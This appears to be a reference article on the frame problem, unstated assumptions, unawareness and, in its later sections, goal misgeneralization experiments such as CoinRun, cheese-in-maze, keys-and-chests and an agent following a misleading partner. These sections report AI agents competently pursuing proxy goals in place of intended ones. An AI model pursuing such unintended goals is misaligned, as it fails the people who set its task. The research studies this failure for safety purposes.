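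Most programs avoid R1D1's fate with a policy that Drew McDermott called "sleeping dog". The program updates the facts it has listed as affected by an action and leaves the rest unchanged without checking them. For example, when a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it updates the cup's location and the contents of the cupboard. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot doesn't check for this because its goal doesn't involve spoons. The policy is fast and usually harmless. If the robot later needs to stir the tea, it will look in the cupboard and find no spoon. But if someone only asks where the spoon is, the robot will answer that it is in the cupboard, and nothing will alert it to the mistake.

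### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor objected that the robot can't be sure it has revised every belief that needed revising. He called this Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking". His argument has four steps:

1. A rational agent takes account of all the relevant evidence it has.
2. Anything the agent knows could be relevant, just as in science any fact could turn out to bear on a theory.
3. An agent that knows a great deal can't examine all of it every time it acts.
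4. If the agent looks only within limits fixed in advance, it may miss relevant evidence.

Fodor concluded that there is a fundamental barrier to explaining this kind of thinking as computation.

*Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) replies that nobody takes account of all the relevant evidence. In its example, you are cooking dinner for Granny. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so you cook osso bucco. You don't remember that she once said good veal is no longer available. Sperber and Wilson consider this normal and reasonable, because thinking has benefits but also takes effort. An agent can start with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, and stop when further thought isn't worth the effort.

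This is a version of bounded rationality, the idea that agents reason as well as their limited time and memory allow. Fodor objected that it doesn't explain where to draw the limits. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, likewise sees no reason to expect an agent that cuts its search short to leave out only what is irrelevant. Sperber and Wilson argue that evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory so that useful things tend to come to mind first. That is plausible in familiar surroundings, but in new ones the first things to come to mind may be those that mattered elsewhere.

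One reply to the claim that an agent can't search everything it knows is that good indexing makes the search fast. A web search for "banana" and "mandolin" finds the pages that contain both words, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone must first realize that bananas and mandolins matter to the task. So even with good indexing, the agent still has to choose what to look up.

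Fodor's comparison with science is also open to question. *So How Does the Mind Work* argues that he confuses common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. A robot making tea doesn't need to see connections that took scientists centuries to find.

McDermott pointed out that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player often overlooks the consequences of a move despite having all the information needed to foresee them. Dennett describes people who plan carefully how to move a piano and then run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggests that people avoid worse trouble largely by remembering cautionary tales and checking their progress often. This is probably the most useful of the four replies for someone building a robot, because the robot no longer has to be certain. But it will hold some false beliefs without knowing it.

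### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the usual justification for the law of inertia, which is that most things don't change when an agent acts. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge on makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon, and turning it off reverses this. Whether an action changes few things or many therefore depends on which properties one counts.

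A logician can describe the fridge's effect on fridgeons in one short rule, but it is harder to justify leaving fridgeons out. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem about induction. He defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so anyone predicting that emeralds will stay green needs some further reason.

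Sperber and Wilson say we can ignore fridgeons because nothing further follows from being one. Refrigerated food, by contrast, keeps longer and tastes different. This explains why people don't use the concept of a fridgeon, but it doesn't show that one set of properties has priority over another in the world itself.

A designer can face the same choice in practice. If a robot records where objects are relative to the room, driving forward changes only the robot's own position. If it instead records where they are relative to itself, driving forward changes every object's position. Leaving old beliefs about the objects alone works in the first case, but in the second it makes the robot wrong about where every object is.

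### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that a program can't pick out what is relevant by following rules, because relevance depends on context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. So the program has to recognize its context, and Dreyfus held that a computer can do this only by applying rules to features of the situation. But which features count depends on a wider context. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, the program must already have recognized a face. To pick out the features of the face from the shadows, it must already have identified the scene as one where faces are likely, such as a home. It must then recognize the home by its features, and so on without end.

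A designer can stop the regress by fixing the possible contexts in advance. According to Wheeler, critics of AI have argued that most researchers did this by working on restricted worlds with few contexts, where they could list everything relevant. The method works in such worlds but doesn't extend to open-ended ones. Rules of thumb for choosing a context don't help either, because the program needs another rule to choose among them. The program could instead apply the same shortcuts everywhere, as some versions of bounded rationality suggest. This would end the regress, but the shortcuts might ignore what matters. The appeal to human error is more helpful, since people misread situations too, and a robot's chain of contexts only has to end at a point that usually works.

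The most doubtful step is the claim that a computer can recognize contexts only through rules about features. A neural network trained to recognize faces doesn't have to identify either the eyes or the face first. Training adjusts its responses to all parts of the image together, and nobody has to write a rule for choosing the context.

### Whether learned systems escape

There is a good case that learned systems avoid the frame problem altogether. A trained policy has no database of sentences to go through after each action. A language model takes in its whole input as it produces each word, so it can connect a fact at the beginning with one at the end without anyone having indexed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the frame problem owes much of its philosophical importance to the assumption that thinking consists of computing with representations. Researchers who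 build robots that react directly to their surroundings don't encounter the logical version of the problem in their daily work.

But a learned system still treats some changes as irrelevant. If a robot's policy chooses the same action whether or not the landing stage is there, the robot is disregarding the stage, even if it has no belief about it. Training determined which changes the policy treats as relevant, and it may have done so wrongly. Dreyfus complained that early reactive robots responded only to fixed features of their environment and not to changes in what those features meant.

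A language-model agent also has something like a database: the record of its own earlier steps. Suppose it lists the files in a folder, and a colleague then deletes one of them. The old list is still in the agent's input, unchanged. If the agent acts on that list without checking the folder again, it is following McDermott's policy, though nobody chose that policy for it. So nobody has to write frame axioms for learned systems, but these systems still depend on things staying the same.

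Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested how language models handle relevance. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse, a free ice cream event, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the trip and suggest a route. The same prompt then adds that there is construction on the way, that the path near the café is closed, and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. The test was zero-shot, meaning that Oka gave the models no worked examples.

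The test ran five trials on each of twelve models and on a compressed version of one of them. ChatGPT 4o marked the answers out of 60 on six criteria, including selecting relevant information, adapting to new information and optimizing the route. ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT 4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models averaged between 0 and 28. Oka concluded that some closed models were beginning to be able to answer the frame problem.

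The scores don't support much of a conclusion. ChatGPT 4o marked its own answers as well as its competitors', although Oka hid the models' names, and no human checked the marks. Four of the thirteen models gave the same answer in all five trials. Oka describes the answers from Phi-3 and its compressed version as identical on the surface, and suggests that small differences in wording or tone explain why one scored 28 and the other 19. If such differences can change a score by nine points, the six-point gap between ChatGPT 4o and Claude means little.

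The task also leaves out most of the frame problem. The prompt lists the facts to consider, and the model only has to pick the ones that matter, so it never has to think of a fact that nobody mentioned. The prompt includes no map, so the answers can't be checked against a correct route. And the model only describes a plan, so it has no chance to overlook a side effect of its own actions, as R1 did with the bomb. In a closer test, a model would pull out the wagon and then be asked where the bomb is.

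### Between planning and acting

The frame problem makes timing part of the qualification problem. The assumption that nothing prevents an action has to be true when the agent acts, but the agent's evidence for it comes from when it planned. The agent relies on the law of inertia to assume that nothing relevant has changed since then. That assumption becomes less reliable as more time passes between planning and acting.

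Suppose a plan depends on twenty facts, all true at the start, and each has a 99% chance of staying true each hour, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are still true is about 82% after one hour (0.99²⁰) and about 20% after eight, so an eight-hour plan is likely to fail even if the agent checked every fact correctly at the start.

The law of inertia is also more reliable for ruling out some changes than others. A planner's model usually includes the effects of its own actions, but often leaves out what other people do in the meantime. In the Yale story, nobody else is present and the wait is short, so a logic is defective if it allows the conclusion that the gun came unloaded. If the gun is left in a shared house for a week, somebody may well have unloaded it.

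## What it means for an agent to assume something it never represents

Four boats leave the same dock and head straight across a river. The first rower is sure the current is weak because it was weak last week. The second thinks it is probably weak. The third has never thought about currents. The fourth boat is a wind-up toy. All four will land in the right place if the current is weak and miss it if the current is strong.

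In ordinary speech, the three rowers and the toy boat all assume that the current is weak. But the first rower has a belief, which may be false, the second has a probability, which may be too high, and the third has neither. The toy boat's behaviour succeeds only when the current is weak, but nothing inside the boat refers to currents.

The third case covers both forgetfulness and deeper ignorance. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. In their example, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may ignore the cactus, but not that it may eat native plants and become a pest. She has all the concepts she needs, so a colleague's remark would be enough to make her aware of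 the danger. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, more strictly calls an agent unaware of something only if it lacks the means to represent it. His example is a man from an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo. The man can't even suspend judgement about where kangaroos live, and a remark about them wouldn't help him unless it also taught him the concept.

### Beliefs ascribed to a thermostat

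One could try to remove the fourth case by saying that simple machines have beliefs too. McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) defends this way of speaking when it helps people predict, understand or repair a machine. It ascribes to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat doesn't need to contain any sentences for this to be legitimate.

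McCarthy set criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine. For example, the beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new observations, and make the machine's behaviour look reasonable given its goals. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to explain the behaviour, which means ascribing none to a stone.

These criteria exclude the belief that the wires to the furnace are intact. The thermostat would have to hold that belief in every state, so ascribing it would not distinguish one state from another or explain anything more about what the thermostat does. Yet the thermostat can't heat the room without the wires. McCarthy still wanted to say that a thermostat whose wires have been cut knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so would help someone fix it.

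His own house had a similar fault. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered which of two thermostats had a mistaken belief about the temperature. Neither did; a valve was stuck, so a controller could not shut off the hot water. Ascribing beliefs to a machine helps describe what it responds to, but a condition it never responds to needs a different description.

### A working definition

The following definition is this reference's own and is not standard in the literature:

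```
A policy assumes condition C, relative to a goal, if
   it achieves the goal where C holds,
   it fails to achieve the goal where C does not hold, and
   it acts the same either way.
```

The situations to compare differ only in C and whatever follows from C. Otherwise the toy boat might miss the landing stage because of a leak rather than the current. The goal matters because a rower who only wants exercise doesn't need a weak current. When success depends partly on luck, one can compare success rates. The more the rate drops when C fails, the stronger the assumption.

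All three rowers satisfy the definition because they all head straight across, whatever they think about the current. A rower who first drops a stick in the water, and aims upstream if it drifts quickly, does not satisfy it. The definition concerns dependence, whether or not the agent has any opinion about C, so it covers both stated and background assumptions.

An agent can assume a condition holds whether or not it has evidence about it. A rower who heads straight across a river, for example, assumes the current is weak. In thick fog, the water looks the same whether the current is weak or strong. No policy that uses only those observations could act differently in the two cases, so a better policy needs another sensor, a question to somebody on the bank, or an action that produces evidence, such as dropping a stick in the water. On a clear day, the rower can see leaves rushing downstream.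 If the rower still heads straight across, the policy didn't use the available evidence, and changing the policy would be enough to correct the mistake.

An agent that could have looked but didn't counts here as having no evidence. Whether it should have looked is a separate question, which depends on how much effort looking would take and how much harm failure would do.

Some agents receive evidence against an assumption but lack the ideas they need to understand it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The bowls were safe only where there were no such mosquitoes, so by using them the doctors assumed that there were none. The doctors could see mosquitoes, but seeing them would not have given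 the doctors a reason to remove the bowls, because they didn't know how the fever spread. To use the evidence, they first needed the idea that mosquitoes could spread the disease.

### The thermostat, the driver and the floor

"Acts the same" has to mean that the agent keeps doing what would work if C held, because the signals it sends can depend on whether C holds. In McCarthy's example, a thermostat signals for less heat. If the valve works, the room cools and the signal eventually changes, but if the valve is stuck, the room stays hot and the signal doesn't change. The thermostat does nothing about the stuck valve, and after six hours of heat it is still sending a signal that makes sense only if the valve can close.

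On this reading, the thermostat assumes that the valve works. It also received evidence that the valve was stuck, because the room stayed hot long after the signal to cool it. A simple thermostat responds only to the current temperature, so it can't use this evidence. A timer that raised an alarm if the room was still hot after an hour would solve the problem without any new sensor.

A driver who turns the key assumes that the tailpipe is clear. The driver has no evidence either way, unless they just walked past the back of the car and saw a potato sticking out. Asked whether there is a potato in the tailpipe, the driver would immediately say no. The driver meets the definition of assuming the tailpipe is clear whether or not they believed it before being asked, because they would turn the key in the same way before and after the question. When the engine fails to start, the driver stops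 acting in a way that would work if the tailpipe were clear, and the assumption ends. If a failure is silent, the agent keeps making the assumption after the goal is lost.

A person crossing a room assumes that a floor with no sign of weakness will hold. The assumption doesn't cover every floor, since most people stop or step back if the boards sag or crack. Rot hidden under a carpet would make it false, but a visible hole wouldn't, because the hole is a sign of weakness. A single successful crossing therefore isn't enough to identify the assumption. We have to compare what the person would do on different floors.

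### Too many conditions

One objection is that this definition makes far too many things count as assumptions. The person crossing the room also depends on the air being breathable, on no aircraft hitting the building, and on gravity not changing. Nobody could list all such conditions, and most are uninteresting.

One way to narrow the set of an agent's unstated assumptions is to choose a range of situations, such as all the houses a robot might work in, and keep only the conditions that vary across them. This excludes gravity, which is the same in every house, but includes loose rugs and weak floorboards. Leaving out conditions that the agent could do nothing about, even if it knew they had failed, narrows the set further. After a plan fails, the search is easier still, because only conditions that were false at the time can be responsible.

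The definition doesn't give a single correct list of assumptions, because someone has to choose the range of situations to consider. A designer who considers only houses in dry climates may never ask about rotten floors. The person studying the agent then faces the qualification problem in the agent's place. The definition can settle whether a policy assumes a given condition, but someone has to think of the condition first. This limitation is smaller than it seems, since most uses of the idea start from a particular failure or worry.

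### McCarthy's case against probabilities

In his 1980 paper on circumscription, McCarthy gave two arguments against the suggestion that an agent should avoid assumptions by giving every condition a probability. Such an agent would treat it as very likely that there is no bridge, and very likely that the boat has no leak, instead of assuming either.

McCarthy's first argument was that the probability of a bridge has no clear meaning in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. It would have to be conditional on three missionaries and three cannibals, with the peculiar habits the puzzle gives them, having arrived at a river. He thought that such a situation as a whole can't be regarded as having a probability, so a probability conditional on it is hard to take seriously. This argument is weak against anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, because they can find a bridge unlikely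 without knowing how often such situations occur.

McCarthy's second argument doesn't depend on what probabilities mean. To assign probabilities, an agent needs a sample space, which is the set of possibilities among which it divides a total probability of 1. McCarthy wrote that people who reach the normal reading of the puzzle first usually "don't even introduce the sample space" that would contain bridges and sea monsters. Even an agent that knew the right probabilities would still need some way to get from the facts to the normal situation. He thought this step required nonmonotonic reasoning, and that an agent using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, would need it too.

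For example, suppose a robot assigns a probability of 95% to the oars being sound and 5% to one being broken. Its sample space leaves out the current entirely, which is different from giving the current a probability of zero. The robot's calculations can therefore be correct and still ignore the current.

A real robot has to start with the possibilities that its designers or its training supplied. McCarthy's argument therefore applies to robots even if, as a defender of probabilities could reply, he was describing human habits and an ideal reasoner would start with every possibility. Probabilities can't replace the step of finding possibilities, but they may still be useful afterwards. McCarthy's own method depends on the same step.

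### Reserving probability for "something else"

Bayesians usually reply by adding one more possibility, "something else", and giving it some probability. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. A robot that gives it 5% will never be certain that the crossing will succeed, and it may keep a little fuel or time in reserve.

The difficulty begins when the robot observes something. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it predicted the observation better than its rivals did. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician George Barnard pointed out that hypotheses must therefore be defined well enough to give the data a probability. "Something else" is too vague for that. Suppose the robot gives 95% to a normal crossing and 5% to "something else", and then sees the far bank sliding sideways, which has a 1% chance in a normal crossing.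 If the chance of seeing this under "something else" is 50%, the probability of "something else" rises to about 72%. If the chance is 0.1%, it falls to about 0.5%. The robot has no good reason to choose either 50% or 0.1%. Even at 72%, it would have no reason to steer upstream, because "something else" doesn't specify a current.

Dennis Lindley replied in the same discussion that a Bayesian's probabilities are conditional on there being nothing new, and that if somebody thinks of a new hypothesis tomorrow, the Bayesian adds it. This is sensible, but Bayes' rule doesn't cover it, since the rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already included.

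Under Karni and Vierø's rule for this step, an agent that learns of new possibilities reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities get. For example, suppose the robot gives 90% to sound oars and 10% to a broken one, and then learns that a strong current could also decide the outcome. If it gives the new possibility 20%, the old ones fall to 72% and 8%, so sound oars remain nine times as likely as a broken one.

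An agent that adds hypotheses along the way can also lose a guarantee about its predictions. Under suitable conditions, an ordinary Bayesian whose initial hypotheses include the true one will come to predict as well as that hypothesis does. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's well-known method for adding hypotheses loses this guarantee, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of it.

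An agent can still expect surprises without knowing what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn to recognize when they have probably overlooked something, as with a new technology for cooling the planet. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a decision maker that has beliefs about its chances of discovering unknown consequences and assigns them a value even though it can't describe them. An agent can therefore use the probability it reserves for surprises to decide how cautious to be, but not to work out what to look for.

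### When the true world is not on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the list of hypotheses includes the true one. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define it as the assumption that the agent starts out giving at least some probability to the environment that produces its observations. They argue that an agent that is part of the world can't count on this, since it is smaller than the world and can't hold an exact model of it.

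Bayesian prediction still has some guarantees without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts more or less. The agent's predictions can never be much worse overall than those of any expert on its list. If it starts by giving an expert a weight of 1/8, its total loss will exceed that expert's by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however long it goes on predicting. A difference of one bit means that the agent gave half as much probability as the expert did to what actually happened.

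Even the best hypothesis an agent considers may be bad, and the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten more heads than tails. In a long enough series of tosses, the lead will swing as far the other way and then back again, without end, so the agent becomes almost certain of each false hypothesis in turn.

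Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong, including badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken conclusions about causes. The guarantee about prediction also doesn't extend to action. For AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, every known proof that it acts well requires realizability.

A plan can succeed even when realizability fails. A rower whose model omits the pebbles on the riverbed doesn't have the true world on their list of possible worlds, but can still cross. An agent can also have the true world on its list and still assume a weak current, if it gives a strong one so little probability that it always heads straight across.

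### Modelling an agent that is unaware

Economists have studied unforeseen possibilities because they affect contracts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) gives the example of someone who contracts to have a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations forbid the planned driveway. This person neither knows about the obstacle nor knows that they don't know about it.

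In a standard model, there is a set of possible states of the world, and an agent knows something if it is true in every state that the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such an agent can be unaware of anything. They required that an agent who is unaware of E:

1. doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E;
2. never knows that it is unaware of E in particular;
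3. is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Together, these requirements rule out unawareness, even though they look mild. Suppose an agent is unaware of the regulations. By the third requirement, it is also unaware of being unaware of them. The first requirement, applied to this second unawareness, implies that the agent doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the regulations. But by the second requirement, the agent never knows that it is unaware of them, so "I don't know that I am unaware of the regulations" is true in every state. In a standard model, an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so it both knows and doesn't know this statement, which is a contradiction.

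This happens because, in a standard model, the agent understands the whole set of states, including those it has never thought of. Not everyone accepts that the result is so general. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent two of them. Elliott also thinks the force of the result depends on what one means by awareness.

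Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, avoids the contradiction by using several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. An agent reasons within one set and can't express the distinctions made only in richer ones. Schipper also shows how choices could reveal the difference between unawareness and a probability of zero. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and can choose among three contracts:

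| | If there is a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | buyer bears the cost | no extra payment |
| Contract 2 | seller bears the cost | no extra payment |
| Contract 3 | seller bears the cost | buyer compensates the seller |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers 2 to 3. A buyer who is certain of the lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 but prefers 2 to 1. Only a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. As Schipper acknowledges, the test is awkward because reading the contracts carefully may make a buyer aware of the lawsuit.

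In most of these theories, an agent that is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of its opposite. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) calls this property symmetry. The rower who has never thought about currents therefore has no view on whether the current is weak or strong. To say that this rower assumes a weak current, one has to compare where the boat lands in a weak current and in a strong one. The rower is also unaware of many things that make no difference to the crossing, and the definition doesn't count those as assumptions.

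## Goal misgeneralization and the experiments behind it

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and those that lead to reward become more likely. If all the training situations share some feature, the agent may learn behaviour that earns reward only when that feature is present. It can succeed throughout training without taking the feature into account, just as a rower who has never thought about currents can cross a river every day as long as the current stays weak.

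CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

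### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when training rewarded an agent for pursuing the intended goal, but the agent competently pursues an unintended one in new situations. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training. The CoinRun agent's proxy goal was to move right.

If the agent had lost its capability, it would have run into enemies or got stuck. The reward wasn't wrong either, since it came only from the coin. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded reaching the right-hand end, an agent that ran there would have earned full reward in the new levels too, even though they wanted it to get the coin.

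| | Does the agent act skilfully in new situations? | Does it earn the training reward there? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | no | no |
| Wrongly specified reward | yes | yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | yes | no |

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of capability, because a skilled agent can do more harm than an incompetent one.

To define the term formally, they ask which of two explanations better fits the agent's path, written τ. One is that the path comes from an agent with some goal R. The other is that it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule for responding to each observation. Each explanation averages over many possible goals or devices, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

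```
p_agent(τ)  = sum over goals R of     p(τ given R) × prior(R)
p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of   p(τ given d) × prior(d)
```

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and `p_agent` is greater than `p_device` on average. The researchers calculated these probabilities on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated themselves. The probability that an agent with a goal had produced the path was 99.99% for a path that led straight to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that wandered at random unless it met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for the other experiments they watched what the agent did and proposed a goal that would explain it.

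*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a definition that applies to any learning system. Under this definition, a system is capable of a task if a little further training or prompting would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent that goal internally or want anything.

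The two definitions can give different results for the same case. Suppose the coin is on a high platform and the agent, which never learned to climb, runs skilfully to the end of the level. The agent earns no reward and its path looks goal-directed, so the case meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability if the agent couldn't quickly learn to climb.

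### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin in the new levels, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

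An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. In Shah and colleagues' replication, the agent trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it got coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' original agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored coins completely.

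A proxy goal other than "move right" would also explain the behaviour. There was always a wall next to the coin in training, and the agent might have been heading for that. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

However, another part of the same system, the "critic", did give the wall a high value. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which guides the part that chooses actions. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxy goals.

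### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger in successive runs. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Including some exceptions to a proxy in training is therefore not always enough to stop an agent from learning it.

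In another maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things.

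In the keys-and-chests game, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

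Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys partly because it succeeded at this more often. They expect proxies to be generally easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often.

### Following the wrong partner

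Shah and colleagues found a case of goal misgeneralization in an agent that other researchers had built to study how agents learn from one another. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between games. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

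Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its observations included the rewards it had received, so it had evidence that something was wrong. It was capable of exploring the spheres for itself, but it kept following the partner as its total reward fell.

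When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. This did less damage than following the bad partner, which produced a large negative total reward. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

An agent can also cause the change that exposes its proxy goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters attack. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. One group of agents trained in games of 25 steps, where monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters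 were gone.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### What predicts the learned goal

Several proxy goals often fit the same training, so it would be useful to know which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes where the goal is an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They tested each agent by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first, with 100 games for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

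The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score. These scores correctly predicted the agent's choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Three things helped to predict what an agent would pursue:

- **How noticeable a feature was to the network.** Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things.
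- **Earlier goals.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.
- **Features shared by both goals.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects, called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. If g is a list of ones and zeros giving an object's features, the agent's value for that object is v(g) = g · Kw. The matrix K describes how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects others. Training on the goal g raises the goal's value to a fixed target T:

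```
new w  =  w  +  [ (T − v(g)) / |Kᵀg|² ] × Kᵀg
```

For a simplified illustration, suppose all features are equally easy to learn, no feature affects another, all values start at 0, and T is 2. Training then divides the missing value equally between the goal's two features:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
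| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training only has to add 1 more, so "cross" gains just 0.5. The finished agent values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2, so if it met both, it would tend to choose the diamond, although its most recent training rewarded only the cross.

With K fitted to a larger set of 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. A version that considered only the last training goal was correct in 77%. A version that included both goals but ignored their order was correct in 87%, so the order had a small effect overall. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it also worked fairly well on agents with two.

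The method may be more useful elsewhere than the particular preferences. All the agents had the same type of network and learned by the same algorithm in the same kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each one only once. They attribute the preference for shape to the type of network. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent preferred colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will prefer shape in a new task.

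### When the reward cannot settle the goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly when training rewards fail to distinguish two goals. Let U be the reward the designers use, V some other goal, S the set of training conditions, and σ any condition, in S or not. Opt(U, σ) is the set of policies that do best at U in σ.

```
Goal-environment ambiguity:
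    for every σ in S,   Opt(U, σ) = Opt(V, σ)

Substantial divergence:
    for some σ,   every policy in Opt(V, σ) does very badly at U
```

Training is ambiguous between the intended goal U and another goal V if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training condition. The goals diverge substantially if there is a condition where doing the best for V means doing very badly at U. If training is ambiguous, that condition must be outside the training conditions. In CoinRun, U is getting the coin and V is reaching the right-hand end, and they diverge in a level where the coin is somewhere else.

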